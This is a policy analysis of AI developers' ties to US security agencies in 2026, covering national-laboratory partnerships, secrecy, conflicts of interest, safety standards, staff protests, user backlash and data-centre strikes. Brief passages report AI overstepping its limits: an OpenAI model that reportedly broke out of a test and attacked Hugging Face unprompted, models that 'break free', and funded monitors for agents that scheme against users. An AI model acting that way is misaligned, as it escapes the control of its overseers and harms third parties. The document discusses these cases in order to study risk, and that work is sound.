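Congress has funded partnerships between AI companies and the Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which look after the country's nuclear weapons. A 2025 law set aside $150 million through 2026 for the laboratories to develop "transformational artificial intelligence models" with industry, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

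Independent safety researchers can apply for funding from much smaller sources. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund that started in 2023 with a little over $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists. Someone who could do either kind of work therefore has a financial reason to choose the laboratories. But the difference in size does not show that anyone has switched, because the law pays for building models and the fund pays for making them safer.

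A security body can also pay for research that has little to do with security, as Britain's AISI does with its alignment projects.

### Access and the national laboratories

Los Alamos, which developed the first atomic bombs, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer called Venado for national security research. Researchers at Sandia are developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control. According to CSIS, AI developers could gain training data in return. They are running short of good data, and the laboratories have decades of scientific records and can produce more data by simulating nuclear reactions, ageing materials and the effects of weapons. A model can help design a simulation, and the results can then train the next model.

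The partnerships also attract spies. An intruder who only wanted to steal a company's model might end up close to nuclear research, and US officials could mistake the theft for preparation for an attack on the nuclear arsenal. CSIS therefore recommends strict identity checks for anyone using the laboratories' shared data, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. These precautions are sensible, but they would reduce the number of people who can check the research. CSIS mentions no safety project that a laboratory has blocked or redirected.

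The best documented case of restricted access involves models rather than secret information. The White House requested that AISI wait for new models until US officials had tested them, but the request was short-lived.

### Secrecy

AP found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. The White House also declined to publish its framework for testing frontier models, and it worked with companies on safety measures that *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes as secret. Officials can have good reasons for withholding this work, since a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker. But without published details, other researchers cannot repeat the tests or check them for mistakes.

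Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected restrictions like these to spread, arguing that governments will be tempted to impose publication blackouts and limit researchers' travel. Officials who are unsure how much a discovery matters may restrict it. The paper illustrates this with a university AI laboratory that starts working under military classification rules and can no longer publish freely or collaborate with foreigners.

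That laboratory is hypothetical. The paper relies mainly on other literature, including Mario Daniels's 2019 history of travel restrictions on American scientists. It also cites proposals by the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, to put military AI research centres in universities. These restrictions and proposals are good reasons to take the risk seriously, but they do not show that defence funding has stopped an AI safety researcher from publishing.

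In 2025 the paper noted that governments already controlled exports of AI hardware and said that similar controls on software were likely to follow. A year later, the Commerce Department imposed such controls on two Anthropic models.

### Who may do the work

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. For two weeks, a Canadian safety researcher at the company needed a licence to study how Mythos 5 behaved, even when working in San Francisco. The order shows how quickly a security measure can exclude researchers because of their nationality, even when it does not target research.

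Security clearances are a more lasting barrier. US agencies normally grant them only to citizens, so a developer that needs cleared safety researchers for its Pentagon work has to exclude many of its foreign staff from it. Those staff can still work on the company's civilian models but cannot see how the military's version fails.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry about researchers being drawn into military work without choosing it. In another hypothetical example, a group of university scientists sees its programme become part of a defence-funded laboratory and move away from open-source research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not oppose working with armed forces, and one of them, Paul Lushenko, teaches at the US Army War College.

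### The Frontier Security Institute

Some safety organisations have chosen to move closer to the security agencies. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, launched the Frontier Security Institute in Washington. The center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) describes the institute as a "translation layer" between AI developers and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. Its first topics are how to secure advanced models, how security staff test and use them, and how AI affects stability between states. Its director, Isaac Harris, served in the US Navy for 23 years and commanded a destroyer.

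The Frontier Security Institute wants to collect what AI developers learn about their models, remove the companies' names and give officials a summary. According to its *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, developers risk breaking antitrust law if they share findings directly, and they are reluctant to speak publicly about threats their models reveal. If two developers had each found that their model could sabotage a water plant, the summary would show officials that the problem was not limited to one company. Outside researchers might never learn which models were involved, and without knowing that, they could not repeat the tests.

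The antitrust obstacle may be smaller than the institute suggests. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already cooperate on safety through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, although that does not mean they can exchange confidential test results.

In *Built for the decisions that actually get made*, the Frontier Security Institute also claims to be independent, with "no commercial pressure, no political alignment, no contracting incentive". CAIS founded and funds the institute, so it does not have to win Pentagon contracts to survive, which is a real advantage over a consultancy. However, the institute is developing a framework with Scale AI for Pentagon tests of frontier models, and Scale AI has its own military AI product, Defense Llama.

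The institute's fellows could have conflicts of interest too. According to Frontier Security Institute's *The Team*, they may keep their main jobs at AI developers or defence contractors while they test models or advise on purchases. Without a rule against it, a fellow could help assess a product that their employer sells. The institute reviews everything that fellows publish under its name, but an editor may not notice what a fellow has left out.

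In July the Frontier Security Institute named its first 14 fellows, most of them from defence and intelligence. They include two former CIA analysts, a wargame designer and a retired destroyer captain. None of their short biographies mentions a job at a frontier AI developer, which is surprising because the institute wants to explain those developers to the government.

So far, the institute seems to have added to the work of its parent organisation, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), rather than changed its direction. CAIS's *Newsroom* lists recent research on AI wellbeing, identity and political bias.

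### Have AI companies changed what "safety" means?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have replaced the methods of safety engineering with weaker ones, and that this helps unreliable models enter military use. They call this substitution "safety revisionism".

Chauncey Starr was a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis. He thought that engineers should measure a risk and that society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered similar to the risks people accept in daily life.

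Once a society has set a limit, engineers can turn it into a target using industry's scale of "safety integrity levels". At level 3, a protective system such as an emergency shutdown may fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place.

No legislature has set such a limit for AI. Companies instead write their own safety frameworks around capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West object that the frameworks use terms such as "large-scale catastrophe" without defining them or attaching a number, so nobody can verify that a model is safe enough.

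They also object to how companies use the term "safety case". Google DeepMind's framework refers to a target "based on a safety case". In traditional engineering, someone outside the company sets the target first, and the safety case then shows whether the system meets it. A company that derives the target from its own safety case both chooses the standard and decides whether it has passed. A Pentagon official who sees the familiar term may assume that the company has followed the traditional process.

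Khlaaf and Myers West believe talk of an arms race with China makes all this easier to accept. They warn that lower military standards could spread to civilian systems such as power grids, because civilian engineers often borrow from military practice.

### What MIL-STD-882 requires

MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard practice for system safety, still follows the older approach. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), covers hardware and software. For a contractor building a surveillance drone whose software sometimes misjudges its height, the process would go roughly as follows.

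1. The engineers record the hazard: the drone could fly into people on the ground.
2. They rate how severe an accident would be and how probable it is. A matrix combines the two ratings into a level of risk.
3. They remove the hazard if they can. If not, they reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, as AcqNotes' *System Safety* explains. A second height sensor might do it.
4. They test whether the change worked.
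5. An official with the necessary authority accepts the remaining risk in writing. Pentagon instructions say who that is, and a higher risk needs a more senior official.
6. The programme keeps track of the hazard for as long as the drone is in service.

A programme cannot easily make its risks look smaller by redefining severity or probability. The standard requires formal approval for such changes, and the U.S. Air Force (2014) did not let its programme offices change the severity categories at all.

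| | MIL-STD-882E | Capability thresholds in company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers examine | One system in its intended use | A general model, often before anyone has chosen a use |
| What they look for | Any accident, rated by severity and probability | A few dangerous abilities |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | A designated official | The company |
| Who can change the definitions | Pentagon authorities, by formal approval | The company |

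### Testing the argument

An incident in spring 2026 supports Khlaaf and Myers West. An intelligence report written with AI wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, an article in the Western Journal, a conservative news site, attributes this account to the Pentagon. A defence specialist quoted in the article thought an analyst had used an ordinary chatbot. No threshold for hacking or biological weapons would have caught the problem, because the error required no dangerous ability. An engineer listing the hazards of writing intelligence reports with a chatbot would probably have put false claims near the top.

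Some people in defence agree with them about testing. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency wrote that the Pentagon should approve models for specific uses and stop judging them in the abstract.

But MIL-STD-882 was not ready for language models either. According to slides from a 2023 conference of the NDIA, a defence industry association, the standard contained no guidance on AI and was under revision. The probability of an error is also hard to rate when it depends on what the user types. Better records of failures would help. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a proposal to let Pentagon and contractor staff report cases where AI caused unintended harm or went beyond its approved limits.

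The standard also doesn't make the decision democratic. The official who accepts the risk works for the Pentagon, and a general could follow every step and still approve the chatbot. An older edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety* (2016), left the acceptable level of risk to "the system user or customer". Khlaaf and Myers West themselves report that Starr thought military organisations give too much weight to collective survival and too little to individual lives.

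The best reply is that capability thresholds serve a different purpose from MIL-STD-882, which works when engineers know what a system is for. A developer releasing a general-purpose model does not know how it will be used, because its customers will include hospitals, armies and criminals. Even a perfect safety analysis of a drone would not reveal that the model inside it could also help someone attack a hospital's network. Finding that out requires testing what the model can do.

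Hacking is now much harder to call speculative than it was in April 2025, when Khlaaf and Myers West could call many of these dangers that. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reported in June 2026 that AI agents could carry out complex cyber tasks by themselves, including finding unknown flaws. The Forum represents the companies, but AISI's tests suggest the same. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, describes how an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Alignment research studies this kind of failure, and *Off Target* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, treats it as a national security problem. An engineer who put such a model into a weapon would need to list "acts without orders" as a hazard and have alignment researchers help estimate how often it happens.

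The two methods can therefore work together. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that applying systematic safety thinking to capability tests can be useful, but they object to using those tests in place of analyzing the actual use.

They have less evidence that company frameworks caused the Pentagon to lower its standards. Their main example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate such models. The task force tested general capabilities, and the Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This shows that the Pentagon was in a hurry, but not that it accepted a company's framework in place of MIL-STD-882. The 2026 dispute over autonomous weapons also fits the theory badly, because the Pentagon wanted to accept more risk than Anthropic, which has one of these frameworks.

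Their point about authority is stronger. An unelected company that writes its own thresholds decides how much danger the public will face. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes keeping the focus on dangerous abilities but having government agencies define the hazard levels, much as they already do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle pathogens.

Security professionals might set stricter limits than the arms-race argument suggests. For *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 of them in the United States, including former senior officials and retired officers. Most put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

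### Has the research measurably changed?

The evidence from the two government testers' publications is mixed. AISI still publishes on a wide range of topics. It has dropped one, bias, and the government made that decision. CAISI's output has fallen more sharply, but the reason is less clear.

A rise in papers on hacking or biological weapons across the wider field would not be enough to show that security agencies were responsible, because researchers may be choosing those topics as models become more dangerous in those areas. The AI Safety Fund names no government among its backers, yet it asked for proposals on biosecurity and cybersecurity, as well as on AI agents and synthetic content. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. One is building a detector for disguised biological threats, and another is building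 monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users.

A better test would compare the topics, publication rates and foreign co-authors of research groups that took security money with those of similar groups that did not, before and after the funding. Neither Khlaaf and Myers West nor Simmons-Edler and colleagues made that comparison, so their claims about the direction of the field remain arguments rather than findings. Even a careful count would miss classified work, because a researcher who left alignment to test weapons in secret would appear in the data only as someone who had stopped publishing.

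## What do military ties cost developers, staff and users?

Google and OpenAI both lost staff over their Pentagon contracts in 2026, and many people deleted ChatGPT in the days after OpenAI signed. Both companies kept their contracts. Users may also face a physical risk, because a data centre that serves an army can become a lawful target even if hospitals depend on it. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

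### What AI professionals thought in 2020

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The researchers used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at companies in six US cities, emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020, and received 160 replies. Of the 140 people who answered the main question, 38 per cent felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 per cent were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. The researchers were testing an assumption many commentators made after the Maven protest, that the technology industry did not want to work with the Pentagon.

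Respondents' willingness to work on a project depended heavily on its purpose. Each respondent read about one of five imaginary contracts that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief in the United States, 86 per cent were willing to work on the project, compared with 42 per cent (eight of 19) of those who read about augmented reality headsets that would make US soldiers more effective in battle. The groups were tiny, but the overall difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant.

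People who disliked a project mostly said they would avoid working on it or raise their concerns with a manager. Very few said they would resign, protest or speak out publicly.

The response rate was 4 per cent, so the people who replied may have held different views from those who did not. Removing the mention of national security from the invitation made no clear difference to the rate, which slightly eases this concern. A later RAND survey of 1,178 software engineers had a lower response rate of 1.1 per cent, according to CSET. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reported that at least a third of the RAND respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

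Both surveys predate chatbots, from a time when an employee who disliked a battlefield project could hope to work on something else. That is much harder for someone who improves a general-purpose model, because a school and an army may both use it. A DeepMind researcher makes this complaint in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), saying that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now harm people without enough oversight.

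### Letters and resignations

In late February 2026, as Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon were failing, nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to The Decoder. They asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

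OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement on 27 February. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy. Altman later apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and within days the company published stricter surveillance terms. Both employees and customers were complaining at the time, so it is hard to say which group persuaded OpenAI to amend the contract.

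Protest at Google had less effect. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter in April against the classified contract, and one researcher told Nolan the total later reached about 1,000. Google kept the contract and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A former employee who resigned over Maven thought layoffs had weakened the staff's position. She also said Google had closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists after 2018, which made it harder to organise. Some employees had not heard about the contract.

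Google also had a better argument for accepting the contract than it had in 2018. Its main rivals had accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk had shown that refusing could harm a company. A manager could reasonably think that turning down the contract would hurt Google without keeping AI off the classified networks.

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, tried to change Google's Pentagon contract before he left by sending DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal with contract wording and ways to oversee military use. By his account, senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign, and the proposal went to policy staff, who did nothing with it until Google had signed. The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that he was unemployed after leaving and had declined an approach from OpenAI's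 safety team. Dean also left Google later, but Turner acknowledges in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that no public information connects Dean's departure to the contract.

More researchers left in October. Sofia Liguori had joined DeepMind to work on routing power through electricity grids. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced its classified contract. She also objected to Google's contract with Israel. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned earlier that month, told the BBC that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified use. Google said it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process and protects employees who raise concerns, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over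 AI deals with US military*.

News organisations have reported few departures compared with the number of people who signed letters, much as the 2020 survey would suggest. But a developer may find some of the people who left hard to replace. Google lost Turner, who had the expertise to help it set limits on military use. The reports also miss people who left quietly or never applied. When Aiken and colleagues asked people how concerns about the Pentagon had affected their careers, the most common answers were where they worked and which projects they chose.

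### A union at DeepMind

DeepMind's British staff have also tried to gain bargaining power through a union. In May 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed a request for recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to Israel and the US military, restore its old promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Only union members voted, so the result does not show how many employees agree.

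Talks with Google produced no agreement. On 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles such disputes, to confirm they had enough support for a ballot. A union official said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to staff on both sides, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot had not yet taken place on 1 December, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of employees the union would represent at 1,200.

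Even a win might not affect the Pentagon contract. British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, as Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) pointed out. A right to refuse certain tasks could plausibly count as a working condition, but a ban on selling to armies looks much more like a business decision. The right to refuse would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because making Gemini better at reading images may improve a weapon even if the person doing it never worked on weapons.

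### People who deleted ChatGPT

The public reacted more quickly. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced its agreement, to nearly four times Friday's number, according to Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that tracks app use. One-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775 per cent that day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States.

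These percentages may make the number of deletions sound larger than it was, because Sensor Tower did not say how many people usually delete ChatGPT. New downloads fell by only 13 per cent on Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday, according to Republic World (2026). ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide.

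The effect lasted at least four days. Sensor Tower's figures run to 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising. Daily uninstalls since the announcement had averaged about three times the previous month's level. The figures do not show how many people came back. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) also described the long-term effect on Anthropic's business as unclear.

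App users can leave more easily than other customers. Someone can replace ChatGPT with Claude on a phone in a minute, but a bank that has built its customer service around one model may need months to switch. Foreign buyers have had another reason to reconsider American suppliers since June, when the US government cut off their access to two Anthropic models. Many of them may care more about losing a service than about how the Pentagon uses it.

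### What the polls asked

Most polls taken during the dispute found majority support for letting companies set limits, but the size of the majority depended on the question and the date. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) describes a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 US adults, conducted for the technology think tank on 25 February, two days before the designation. Given a choice, 53 per cent said companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, including by banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to ITIF's poll memo (2026), 29 per cent said companies should have to give the military full access to ensure national security.

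In an Economist/YouGov poll of 6–9 March, 44 per cent of respondents said AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, and 25 per cent said the military should be able to use them any way it wants. Democrats favoured the companies by 64 to 10 per cent, while Republicans favoured the military by 47 to 24 per cent (YouGov, 2026).

Republican support for company limits was higher in the earlier poll, at 43 per cent. Trump attacked Anthropic between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. But the question in the first poll also mentioned surveillance and autonomous weapons, which probably made the limits sound more reasonable. The two polls cannot show how much of the drop came from each.

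People could also agree with both of Anthropic's exclusions and still think that Congress, not a company, should decide them. A poll from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation found that three-quarters of Americans supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the group's president cited the result in arguing that policymakers should write the rules. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters questioned on 8–12 March sided with Anthropic over Hegseth, so a large share either disagreed or had no firm view.

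### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iran's war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February. The next day, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, causing fires and power cuts. A third centre, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, perhaps by a drone strike nearby.

Cloud companies normally run several separate sites so that one can take over if another fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that these attacks knocked out two of the three groups of sites in Amazon's Emirati region at once. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food delivery apps. SMEX reported that Iran damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again in March and April, and that Amazon expected full repairs to take months. SMEX also cited civil society reports that US and Israeli forces had hit at least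 two data centres in Tehran.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the March attacks on data centres, citing the centres' support for US military and intelligence networks. On 31 March, Iranian state media threatened a dozen American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Palantir, Apple and HP, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* (2026).

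### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Under Article 52(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that this definition binds Iran, Israel and the United States as customary law, although they have not joined the treaty.

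Suppose a commercial data centre holds the patient records of 12 hospitals and also runs a system that finds targets in drone footage for an air force at war.

1. The targeting system helps the air force fight, so the building makes an effective contribution to military action. The hospitals' use of the same building does not change that. A contract between the cloud company and the air force would not be enough if the air force's work ran somewhere else.
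2. Destroying the building would interrupt the air force's search for targets, which is a definite military advantage. If the air force had only trained its model there and now ran it elsewhere, this test would fail.

The building is therefore a military objective, but an attack on it must still be proportionate. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. States and lawyers disagree about what counts as harm when military and civilian users share a building.

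| Expected result of the attack | View of the United States and Israel | View of the International Committee of the Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Patients die because doctors cannot see their records | Counts | Counts |
| Technicians in the building die | Counts | Counts |
| Fire destroys servers used only by the hospitals | Does not count | Counts |
| People cannot use a banking app for a day | Does not count | Does not count |

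Backups can change whether an attack on a shared data centre is justified. If another data centre would take over the targeting system within a minute, the attacker would gain very little, and even a few expected patient deaths might be excessive. If the air force had no backup but the hospitals did, the same attack would be much easier to justify. There is no formula for this comparison, and an attacker has to consider only the harm it could foresee. It may not know that hospitals use the building, because cloud companies keep such information secure.

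An attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as disabling the targeting system through a cyberattack if that would work. The air force has its own duty to keep military systems away from civilian ones where it can. South Korea built a separate defence data centre, so a North Korean attack in 2017 did not affect civilian data. Amazon makes self-contained data centres for the Pentagon.

On the public evidence, Iran's case for attacking the Amazon data centres is weak. Iranian state television said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but the law requires an attacker to identify that role before striking. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. No public information shows that any army was using these particular centres, and US rules generally keep Pentagon cloud data in the United States or on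 Pentagon premises. Military use is still possible, because AI for urgent operations works faster on computers near the fighting, and secret evidence could change the assessment. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) concludes that the public record does not establish that the attacks were lawful.

The law may not protect a company's civilian customers if an enemy ignores it. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* argues that the attacks fitted Iran's aim of harming America's Gulf allies. If so, Iran may have chosen the data centres more for their American owner and Gulf location than for any military work inside them, and it might have attacked Amazon even without a Pentagon contract. But military contracts make it easier for an enemy to present such an attack as legitimate.

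OpenAI's decision to supply the Pentagon only through the cloud makes the data centre part of the military system, which puts civilians at risk. The risk is much smaller if the classified model runs in a building with no civilian customers.

### What do developers gain in return?

Income from the Pentagon varies greatly between companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, so military work was already a large business for them before the dispute over frontier models. OpenAI's 2025 contract was capped at $200 million, so a lasting loss of ordinary subscribers could have cost the company more than the contract was worth.

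Military work can also give developers influence over how armies use AI, which many AI professionals value. In the 2020 survey, just under half of those who answered a question about benefits chose the ability to influence the Pentagon. OpenAI obtained a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance in its amended contract, which is some evidence that a supplier can have such influence. But Google accepted terms that give it no veto, and Kirsch doubted that it could even follow what the military does with its models. A supplier's influence therefore depends on what it demands before signing, which is also when its staff can help most.

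A company that refuses all defence work may disappoint employees too. Some respondents to the 2020 survey wanted to protect their country, and 36 per cent would have expressed interest in joining the project described to them. These employees rarely write open letters, so managers who judge opinion by protests may underestimate their number. But the survey measured interest in particular projects, most of them far from combat, so it cannot show that many people would leave a developer that refused to supply autonomous weapons.

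## How could civilian and security roles be separated?

The US government sets standards for AI models, tests, buys and uses them, and promotes the companies that make them. Most proposals for separation would change who sets the standards and who runs the tests. The Pentagon could still buy and use models under these proposals, though some would limit what it may do with them.

| Function | Who holds it in December 2026 | What proposals would change |
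|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | The NSA for covered frontier models; CAISI, with industry, for voluntary standards | NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners; an international agency could set common safeguards |
| Running the test | CAISI for unclassified tests; the NSA and partner agencies for classified ones | Federally funded research centres would assess models against the classified benchmark; outside evaluators would work inside developers |
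| Buying | The Pentagon and other agencies | Nothing in government, but developers could sell through defence subsidiaries |
| Using | Armed forces, intelligence services, civilian agencies | Congress would limit autonomous weapons and surveillance |
| Promoting the industry | The White House, the Commerce Department and CAISI | CAISI would give this up if Congress copied its 1974 reform of nuclear regulation |

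### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the army's wartime bomb programme. In 1954 it told the commission to both encourage and license private nuclear power. The commission therefore built weapons, promoted an industry and decided whether that industry's plants were safe. In hearings that began in 1972, reactor specialists from the commission's own laboratories said they doubted its rules on emergency cooling were strict enough. Critics argued that the commission's commitment to nuclear power gave it a reason to ignore such doubts.

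Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing and inspection of civilian plants. Another new agency took over weapons and research, and became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Officials who decided on licences therefore no longer worked for the agency that had to show progress in nuclear power.

The reform did not change attitudes at once. Many of the regulator's staff came from the old commission, and the presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the old promotional outlook still influenced them. Creating a separate agency also did not protect its leaders from dismissal by the president. NRC commissioners serve five-year terms, but Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

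Congress also left weapons plants outside the NRC's licensing, so the Energy Department went on making warheads and judging the safety of the factories that made them. Congress did not create a safety board for those sites until 1988, and the board can recommend changes but not order them.

A similar law for AI would take CAISI out of the Commerce Department and end its duty to oppose foreign regulation of American products. That would remove the conflict between testing and promotion, but not the NSA's conflict of interest over covered models. The new agency would need its own laboratory and far more money than CAISI has. Unlike the NRC, which can refuse a licence, CAISI cannot stop a release, so the new agency might also have little influence. Civilian and military work was easier to separate in the nuclear field because a power reactor and a warhead are different machines, whereas a hospital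 and an army can run the same AI model.

Congress could take the smaller step of giving CAISI a basis in law. The Biden administration set up its predecessor without a specific statute, so a commerce secretary could rename and redirect it by announcement. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, would have written the institute into law, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Such a law would cost little, but it would not guarantee a budget, and legislators could use it to make promoting American industry part of the centre's permanent mission.

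### An outside check on the NSA's threshold

In its October 2026 plan, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research and development centres assess covered models. Federal agency officials with clearances would still make the final decision. The Pentagon would appoint the centres, which are private non-profit organisations that do long-term research for a government sponsor. The plan names units of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, as well as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way through the FedRAMP programme.

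A second team could catch ordinary mistakes. For example, the NSA's testers might stop a model's simulated attack too early and rate the model just below the threshold when it belonged above.

The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, but they do depend on money from the Pentagon. The Federation counts their existing work for the agencies that write the benchmark as an advantage, but a centre that called the NSA's threshold wrong would be criticising a client. The plan therefore protects well against industry influence but much less well against deference to the security agencies, which was the weakness it was meant to fix. Letting NIST choose the assessors would help a little.

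An extra assessor would also use up some of the time available for a review, which can last at most 30 days. The Federation accepts this drawback and considers it manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and specialists.

The plan would also make the choice of trusted partners more transparent. NIST would consult the heads of the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A regional electricity company could see whether it qualified and complain if the government passed it over for a less important rival. The criteria would give attackers a better idea of who has the strongest models, though Anthropic had already described the kinds of organisation in Project Glasswing.

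### Limits in statute

A law can limit what the armed forces do with any model, including one they downloaded without a contract. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included such limits in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill on defence policy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

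Under the draft, people would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, interrupt it and take manual control. The draft would require the weapon to record the data and logic it used to select targets, and the Pentagon to record failures and near misses. AI could never decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would also turn the weapons review in Directive 3000.09 into law, so Hegseth's board could no longer waive it.

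The draft is much weaker than Anthropic's exclusion. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it would probably allow a drone to choose and attack a target by itself if an operator could watch and stop it. AI could still help choose targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. The Arms Control Association found the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. Congress could therefore pass rules for weapons and leave contracts to set many of the limits on surveillance.

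Testing would be the main cost. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

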